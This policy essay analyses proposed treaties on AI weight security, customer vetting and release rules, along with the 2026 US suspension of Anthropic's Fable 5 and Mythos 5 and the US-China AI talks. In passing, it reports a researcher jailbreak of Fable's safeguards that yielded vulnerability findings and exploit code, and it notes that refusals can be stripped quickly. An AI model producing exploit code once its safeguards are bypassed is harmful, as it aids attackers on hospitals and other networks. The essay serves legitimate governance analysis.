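AI specialists have published several designs for international agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues devoted part of *Superintelligence Strategy* to nonproliferation. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft agreement with fifteen articles, meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until they can do so safely. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and listed the provisions of a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international AI agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

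| Proposal | Main regulated object | Weight security | Checks on model users | Rule on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Chips, weights and AI services | Company measures, with intrusion tests required by governments | A company measure, not a treaty duty | Ban for models as good as expert virologists |
| Scher and colleagues | Training, chips and research | None | None | None |
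| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a training threshold | Audits of developers | None, only checks on cloud customers | None |
| Belfield | Chips | Left to the companion agency and to features of the chips | None | None in the agreement, though national regulators could block a release |

None of the four contains both duties and a release rule in treaty form. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest in spirit. They want weights protected against terrorists and disloyal employees but not against superpowers, partly because a large share of researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They argue that removing these researchers would drive talent abroad and weaken the companies. The only international rule they propose for weights is the ban on publishing expert-level virologist models, which they compare to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is a good precedent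 for stating a prohibition, but it has no inspectors, so it is a poor precedent for checking compliance.

For safeguards, they prefer liability to licensing. A developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause grave harm, which would give it a reason to keep improving its safeguards without waiting for an agency to learn the latest methods. But a small company couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a victim in one country may struggle to collect compensation from a developer in another.

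The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has no article on weight security or customer checks because it is meant to prevent the creation of dangerous models. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. They accept in their notes that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. They would instead prevent large changes to older models by capping further training at 10^23 operations.

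These limits would hardly affect a criminal gang. Sixteen H100 chips need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, whereas removing a model's refusals can take minutes. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and GLM-5.3 needs at least 217, so a gang could run it on three chips without reaching any of the draft's thresholds.

The gap is partly deliberate, and Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different aspects of AI. They also concede that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by being run, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as training. The hacking results of 2026 made that concession much more important.

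Scholefield and colleagues include a form of weight security duty in their treaty. Accredited private firms would audit the security of any developer whose training exceeds a compute threshold, and government institutes would test the models. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, including a risk of malicious use, the government would have to pause development. But the treaty has no separate rule for releasing a model for download, which could be dangerous even if the model is acceptable as a monitored service.

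Belfield's agreement gives governments the strongest reason to enforce its rules. States that failed the agency's standards could not import advanced chips, and because chips go out of date quickly, the loss would soon hurt. Resolution 1540 has no such penalty. The penalty works best on countries that want large data centres. A country that merely let a website offer stolen weights would need storage and an internet connection, but not advanced chips.

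### An illustrative set of clauses

A treaty on weights and access could combine parts of these instruments and drafts. The wording and numbers below are only illustrations.

| Clause | What each government would promise |
|---|---|
| Covered models | To apply the treaty to any model that, without its safeguards, gives substantial help with a mass-casualty biological attack or a destructive cyberattack |
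| Security level | To make everyone who holds covered weights protect them well enough to stop criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders |
| Customer checks | To make companies verify identity and purpose before they weaken a covered model's safeguards for anyone, and to bind resellers to the same rule |
| Release rule | To prohibit publication of covered biological models, and to allow publication of covered cyber models only after tests and a six-month delay |
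| Incident notice | To require companies to report a suspected theft within 24 hours, and to warn other parties within two more days |
| Criminal offences | To punish the theft of covered weights, trade in them or in vetted accounts, and knowingly supplying a model for an attack |
| Help for poorer states | To pay into a common fund for investigators, testing and supervised access |
| Periodic review | To let each restriction lapse after two years unless the parties renew it |

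The main choice in defining covered models is whether to measure the computing used to train them or their abilities. Computing is easy to measure in advance but is only a rough guide to danger. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Abilities are the right thing to measure, but the tests are immature. A sensible compromise would use computing to decide which general models need testing, and the test results to decide which duties apply. Biological models trained on dangerous pathogens would need testing whatever their size.

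The security clause must specify whether it covers governments' own copies of model weights. The nuclear convention exempts military material, and a similar exemption would make an AI treaty easier to sign. But it would leave out military copies, which are as dangerous in a thief's hands as a company's. The tool used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks came from the US National Security Agency. Governments could accept the security duty for their own copies and still keep foreign inspectors out of military sites.

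It would be better for companies to decide which customers to accept, because a government that approves every user could also shut out critics and foreign competitors. Government agencies have intelligence that companies lack, so they would warn companies about known suspects. An independent body would hear appeals.

The release rule can be either a fixed prohibition or a limit that experts can adjust. A short ban on models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon belongs in the main text, and is easier to explain to a parliament. The cyber delay should be in an annex because its value depends on how quickly defenders fix vulnerabilities. The rule also needs an exception for abilities that anyone can already download.

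A treaty that requires incident notices must specify whether companies report suspected thefts or only confirmed ones. Companies would prefer to report only confirmed thefts, but confirmation can take months. Reporting suspected thefts will produce false alarms, which is another reason to keep the notices confidential. Other governments also need quick answers to their questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days to answer a request for clarification, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows five, which is still long if a thief is already selling the file.

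The criminal clause has to cover a general-purpose tool, so it punishes conduct because a test of what a program is "primarily" designed for doesn't work. The offences would probably deter employees, resellers and hosting firms more than terrorists, who already risk life in prison. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) informally guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it concerns researchers and companies with careers and investments to lose.

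Help for poorer states can be voluntary or compulsory. Resolution 1540 only invites governments to offer assistance. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a stronger precedent, the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure nuclear and chemical weapons material in the former Soviet Union. The United States helped because insecure material in Russia also endangered Americans. The same reasoning applies to a cloud company in a country with no trained cyber investigators, and it supports requiring richer members to contribute to an assistance fund.

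The review clause determines what happens if the parties can't agree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the restrictions continue unless the leading powers agree to change them, with a review conference every three years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends restrictions for a fixed period, during which a new expert organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. A fixed period suits rules on weights and access, because many of them will become pointless as open models catch up. But Finke warns that developers would prepare for the expiry date. A company might stockpile finished models and publish them the day a rule lapsed, so the rules should expire at different times.

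Finke suggests requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, to give the other parties time to respond. This reasoning doesn't apply to weights, because a state can allow their publication the day it leaves the treaty. The treaty should therefore provide that a state's duties on models already covered continue after it withdraws. This would be hard to enforce, but it would at least make publication a breach of the treaty.

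### Checking security and customer checks

Companies can be careless even when a government has passed the right laws, and audits are the usual remedy. An auditor of weight security would review the list of machines that hold the weights, the names of people who can copy them, the access logs and the limits on outgoing data. Scholefield and colleagues favour accredited private auditors under public supervision, partly because security audits need less sensitive information than tests of the models. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one, so the supervising agency should assign the auditors.

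Another option is to station inspectors permanently at the company. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests something similar for AI companies that might conduct banned research. Resident inspectors would notice things that an annual audit would miss, such as a door that staff prop open. The inspectors might also become too friendly with the people they inspect, which is a good reason to rotate them.

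Employees often know about bad security long before an inspector does. Scher proposes that several employees from different divisions sign regular statements of compliance, which would make a cover-up harder to organise. Rewards may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could require similar rewards, as well as protection, for people who report a concealed theft.

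Test intrusions directly measure how well a company's security works. A team hired by the regulator would try to steal a decoy file, as large as the real weights but worthless, so a successful theft would not expose the real ones. If the team got the file out, the company would clearly have failed, but a failed attempt would show only that the company had resisted that team and those methods.

The same tests can help inspectors interpret a company's incident records. A company that reports no break-ins may have excellent security or may be failing to notice them. Suppose testers break in ten times without warning and the staff notice eight of the break-ins. If the company also reports four real break-ins that year, the true number is probably around five. If the staff had noticed only two of the tests, the true number would probably be around twenty. Real attackers may be stealthier than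 the testers, so even these estimates could be too low.

Test purchases are the best way to inspect customer checks. Inspectors would apply for vetted access with a false identity or an implausible purpose, and stop as soon as the company approved them. If a company wrongly admits a share *q* of such applicants, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A company that admits one in ten has only a 4% chance of passing 30 tests. One that admits one in a hundred has about a 74% chance, and inspectors would need around 300 tests to be reasonably sure of catching it. Test purchases are therefore good for exposing careless companies but much less useful for ranking good ones.

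Police already use stings against drug dealers and people seeking materials for weapons of mass destruction. Scher and colleagues expect cross-border stings to raise serious concerns about sovereignty, so each government would normally test its own companies, and foreign observers would review a sample of the results. Resellers need testing too, because criminals will look for the easiest seller to buy from.

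All these methods depend on a government that wants to know what they would reveal. Some arms control treaties allow challenge inspections at short notice when other governments suspect that it doesn't. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand one at any site, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but no party has ever demanded one. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Once the council agreed, the inspected country would have 24 hours to grant access. It could easily delete a file of weights in that time, though it could not empty a large data centre. A treaty on weights would do better to require tamper-evident logs, with a copy held outside the company, than to rely on challenge inspections.

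### Why inspectors are a risk, and why weights are hard to count

Anyone who checks a company's security learns how to defeat it. An audit report that lists unpatched machines and poorly paid administrators would be useful to a thief. The risk is greater if inspectors hold copies of the models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bars inspectors from taking storage devices away from a training site, but the same article requires governments to give the agreement's technical body copies of models from monitored training runs, including the final version, when it asks for them.

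Suppose that eight developers each have a 1% chance a year of losing their model, and that an inspectorate with copies of all eight has a 1% chance a year of losing all of them. Adding the inspectorate raises the chance of at least one leak only from 7.7% to 8.6%. But it doubles the expected number of models lost in a year, from 0.08 to 0.16, because a single failure at the inspectorate exposes all eight. Intelligence services would also see the inspectorate as an exceptionally good target, so its actual risk may be higher than 1%.

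The draft by Scher and colleagues also has a wording problem. One article requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China, while another denies parties access to models they did not train. A final text would need to state that the duty to share information never includes weights.

Fear of exposing commercial secrets also causes resistance to inspections. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He proposes limiting data centre inspections to the largest sites and to randomly chosen chips. To check weight security, inspectors could work under escort on the company's own machines and leave with only a list of passes and failures. They could test a model through a supervised connection, without receiving its weights.

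AI might eventually reduce the need for human access. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that would examine code on site and report only whether a project complied with the rules. Scher points out that inspectors would have to know that the reviewing AI had seen the right material, that nobody had tricked it and that it was doing the job honestly. Until they can know this, an AI reviewer is better used to assist inspectors than to replace them.

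Weights are harder to account for than chips, even for a perfect inspectorate. Belfield estimates that a registry of the most advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies. An inspector can take last year's stock, add deliveries, subtract chips sold or destroyed, and compare the result with the number on the shelves. A shortfall means chips are missing. This method fails for weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the company's records would still balance.

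Inspectors can still record how many authorised copies of the weights exist, how many people are allowed to make more, and how much data leaves each site. Measuring outgoing data is probably the most useful, although it can't detect copies that left before the measurements began or were carried out on a portable drive.

Users are difficult to count because one reseller's account may serve thousands of people, and one criminal may have ten accounts. Inspectors also can't tell from the number of accounts what people do with them. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous tasks. To check use directly, inspectors would have to read private conversations. They could instead examine a random sample of cases that a company had flagged, with the names removed, and judge whether its staff had responded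 properly.

The parties could therefore verify that known companies were guarding declared copies and checking declared customers, but they could not rule out the existence of other copies. Scher notes that small AI systems that run on consumer hardware are especially hard to detect. If a treaty required governments to certify that no terrorist had a covered model, none of them could honestly do so.

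## Keeping models from criminals and keeping them from rival states

Governments can accept a treaty they can only partly verify if none of them gains much by breaking it. This is roughly true of a treaty against misuse by terrorists and criminals. A ransomware gang that stole a model from a company in California could use it against hospitals in Shanghai, so China benefits when American companies guard their weights, and the United States benefits when Chinese companies do. But China has no reason to sign a treaty that helps keep American models from the Chinese government, because any advantage this gives the United States is a disadvantage for China.

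The same controls can keep models from both criminals and rival states. Encrypted weights and limits on outgoing data hinder spies as well as gangs. Customer checks can screen applicants by intended use or by nationality. If a treaty didn't specify which, one government could use the checks against another while claiming to fight crime. An American order of June 2026 gave other governments reason to worry about this.

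### How two rules treat the same applicants

Suppose four applicants want access to a restricted model that is good at hacking. A rule based on nationality would admit only Americans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the June order treated as foreign anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Under a rule based on vetted purpose, access would depend on who the applicants are and what they want to do, wherever they come from.

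| Applicant | Rule by nationality | Rule by vetted purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian engineer who protects hospital networks in São Paulo | Refuse | Admit, once the hospital confirms the work |
| An American in Ohio who wants to extort money from hospitals | Admit | Refuse, if the check exposes the false purpose |
| The security team of a state-owned Chinese bank | Refuse | Admit, for tests on the bank's own systems |
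| A Delaware company that a foreign intelligence service secretly runs | Admit | Admit, if the cover story is good enough |

For a treaty against criminals, the nationality rule admits the wrong one of the first two applicants. It also admits the Delaware company, so it isn't a reliable barrier to foreign spies either. Only a check on the company's real owners has much chance of stopping it.

The Chinese bank is the hard case. It needs protection from the same gangs as an American bank, and its stated purpose may be true. But its staff work for a state that the United States regards as a rival, and they could pass on what they learn to military hackers. Vetting the bank's purpose can't remove that risk. American companies have so far refused such applicants. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic included no Chinese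 institutions in Project Glasswing, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a Commerce Department letter that led it to switch off both models worldwide, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The licence requirement for foreigners covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order also affected the US National Security Agency, which was using the latest version of Mythos.

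Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions that the letter cited. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order's stated legal basis therefore concerned rival states.

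The US imposed the export controls because of a weakness that a criminal of any nationality could have exploited. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account of the government's side, which was that the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Some reports also said officials feared a China-linked group would use the technique, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that these reports rest on anonymous sources.

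The order was therefore poorly matched to the danger. It required a licence for a Canadian who worked for a legal software company but not for an American criminal who knew the technique. Anthropic kept the American out only because it could not tell the two apart. The Canadian's employer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June.

Anthropic disputed that there was much danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. These findings come from the company's own test of its own product. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The filter applies to every user regardless of nationality, so the eventual fix was the kind of measure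 that a treaty against criminals would require.

The government relaxed the order in two steps.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public, with strong safeguards | Open to a small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreigners; Anthropic switches the model off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for approved organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff |
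| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | Open to the public worldwide again | Open to vetted partners, American ones first |

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the first step included more than 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

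Accounts of the second step disagree. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that the government was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users, and S&P Global (2026) called the reversal partial. But Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic gives the same account. The confusion probably arose because Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and was consulting the government before adding foreign ones. After 30 June, foreigners no longer needed an export licence, but they did need an invitation from Anthropic. The government kept some influence over those invitations because Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to reinstate the licence requirement.

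### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order's legal basis was shaky because Fable's users never receive the weights, so nobody had exported anything in the usual sense. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

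American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that using a chatbot qualifies, because the user never sees the technology itself. The government could answer that a rival can copy a model by distillation. But export law excludes compiled programs, the version of software that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from one to the original code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make using a chatbot a deemed export.

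Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal framework at least plausible. He thinks export law fits weights best, since they are the actual technology. But a control on weights alone would have shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some the company needed to fix the safeguards, without affecting ordinary users.

The United States had already tried to control weights directly. Its January 2025 rule on closed weights, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, also capped chip exports by country, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The rule was better drafted than the 2026 order because it applied to all companies and specified what it controlled. But it sorted buyers mainly by country, as one would expect of a rule about rival states.

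### What critics and defenders made of the order

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for acting quickly. If officials believe a safeguard has failed, they can stop access first and examine the technical evidence afterwards, because an attacker won't wait for the review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the government had assessed the risk itself. He added that a letter of this kind doesn't need approval from other departments, as export licences usually do.

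Some members of Congress disliked this. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk and whether the department had followed the legally required consultation process. At Kessler's hearing, the senior Democrat on the committee, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but through a transparent legal process. It argued that if the government made every developer withdraw models over such narrow flaws, nearly all new releases would stop.

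Other critics thought export control was the wrong tool. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, as with chips, which inspectors can track by serial number. That is true once anyone else has the weights, but it is too sweeping for closed models, since Anthropic shut down its own within hours.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) focused more on the effect abroad. Cutting off foreigners also cut off allied governments' AI safety institutes, which test models and share what they find. The control was meant to make the United States safer, but it excluded some of the people best able to discover that a model was dangerous.

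A treaty against misuse could reasonably require governments to have an emergency power to suspend a model. A suspension should depend on what the model can do and whether its safeguards work, and should apply to all users until the developer has repaired the safeguards. HSF Kramer notes one lasting effect of suspending access by nationality instead: Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship. A company applying such a rule needs to know the nationality of every user, including the hundreds of millions who have done nothing suspicious.

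### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the talks.

After Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". No American official had come closer to proposing a treaty on weights and access. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a much vaguer commitment.

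The dialogue took place in September, around Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it the countries' first, although it was only the first since the Geneva meeting. Trump was publicly unenthusiastic, posting that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026), while Xi urged safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The visit did produce an agreement to create a channel between the two governments for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could be useful after an incident if someone with authority answers it.

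The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ considerably. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would work out joint guardrails, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives a narrower account from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

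*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency, mentions neither agreement. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The only new joint step it records is a decision to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

Both governments have confirmed a dialogue and held a round of it, and they have reportedly agreed to open a safety channel. November's guardrails are at most a shared intention, since even Trump said nobody had defined them. The protocol on non-state actors would matter most for terrorism and crime, but the evidence for it is what Bessent said in May. Neither his account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese one mentioned it again. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

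A global treaty looked less likely than a bilateral understanding. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. His remark combines the two aims by treating criminal misuse as a reason to stay ahead of a rival.

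Xi also said that the two countries' cooperation against telephone and online fraud had brought good results. This is encouraging because police forces that already work together on scams have some experience of sharing evidence about criminals while their governments compete.

### How much the two governments should promise

MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks, in which technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models for help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and how they reduce those risks. The governments would not trade concessions or seek a treaty or even shared norms. Their example is the nuclear statement of 2024, in which each president had his own reasons for keeping humans in control and both said so at the same time. The talks would leave out chip controls and Chinese access to American models. They would cover how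 to make open models safer, but the United States would not press China to publish fewer of them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

Talks like these can begin without inspectors and are less likely to collapse over a trade dispute, but they depend on who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that in Geneva the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade. The proposal also leaves out the decisions that matter most to a criminal, which are whether a dangerous model stays closed and who may use it, so a government could attend a briefing on customer checks and still not require them.

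Paul Triolo, one of two more ambitious analysts whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, suggests a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. This comes close to a treaty on weights and access. Model theft would be the awkward item, because both governments would gladly condemn theft by criminals, but neither would readily promise to stop its own spies from stealing models.

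Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek agreements that put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants the United States to tighten export controls, and thinks the two countries could still cooperate on safety. He may be right, but China would be accepting limits from a government openly trying to keep it behind. His proposal mainly concerns how far the two countries develop AI rather than who may use the models they already have.

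The essays on non-state actors that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published together fall somewhere in between. Besides common safety guidelines, Chan proposes that the two countries exchange information on people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their requests and possibly their identities. This would help a company in one country recognise a gang that a company in the other had banned. The exchange would need limits, since a government could list a dissident as a suspected criminal. Chan's third proposal is an emergency hotline, which the countries could use if, for instance, a group attacked one of them and made the attack appear to come from the other. The channel announced in September could serve this purpose.

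Qi Haotian would start with small, separate projects, such as having both countries adopt similar safeguards for chemical and biological questions, so that officials learn to work together before they attempt anything larger. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese contributor, thinks two countries are not enough. He would extend any agreement between them into a wider non-proliferation system through the United Nations, whose Resolution 1540 already obliges states to police private actors' access to other weapons. O'Hanlon, the least hopeful, expects such efforts to succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against each other.

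Biology is probably the best place to begin, because neither government gains if an amateur can make a pathogen. But both governments' armed forces and intelligence services want hacking abilities, so a red line on cyberattacks would soon raise questions about the two states' own conduct.

### The fear of exclusion

Qi's main reservation is about countries other than the United States and China. Many developing countries are more exposed to cybercrime and have fewer people to investigate it, and he wants cooperation to help them instead of shutting them out of the technology. If only a few rich countries got the best defensive models, the rest would have weaker tools against the same gangs.

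After the June order, America's allies came to share this fear. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that after the controls ended, Anthropic continued with plans to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but the Commerce Department could still withdraw access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

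Exclusion can also worsen the "safety arbitrage" that worries Chan. A hospital that fails an American company's check because it is Brazilian will probably turn to the least restrictive supplier, as a criminal would, or to a downloaded Chinese model. The lenient supplier then earns money from honest customers and has less reason to become stricter. A minimum standard shared by the United States and China would help a great deal, because their companies make most of the leading models, but it would not bind a cloud company in a third country that offers one of the open models.

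There is a reasonable case against admitting everyone. A poorly funded hospital may guard its account badly, and few American officials would agree to give a Chinese state bank a model that could attack American banks. A treaty could reduce the conflict without removing it. Members could promise to judge applicants from every member state by the same evidence, and to declare any refusal on national security grounds. Other governments could then see how often a member used this exception.

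Applicants refused on those grounds could still get some of the benefit, such as early fixes for the software they use. Anthropic already lets some security firms run a restricted model for clients, who receive only the results. A Chinese bank could hire a firm that both governments accept, but it would have to trust outsiders with a list of its weaknesses, which many banks would refuse to do.

Britain is trying to bring more countries into the discussion. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)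 reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, so a compact agreed there would partly answer the objection about exclusion. The United States and China are closest to agreement on human control, since Xi has repeatedly asked for it and Trump, according to Bessent, has accepted it for major military operations. The compact's provisions on incidents and independent checks would be more useful against terrorists and criminals. A duty to disclose incidents could cover the theft of model weights, and independent checks could cover a company's security and its vetting of customers. Britain would have to persuade the other members to write both into the text.
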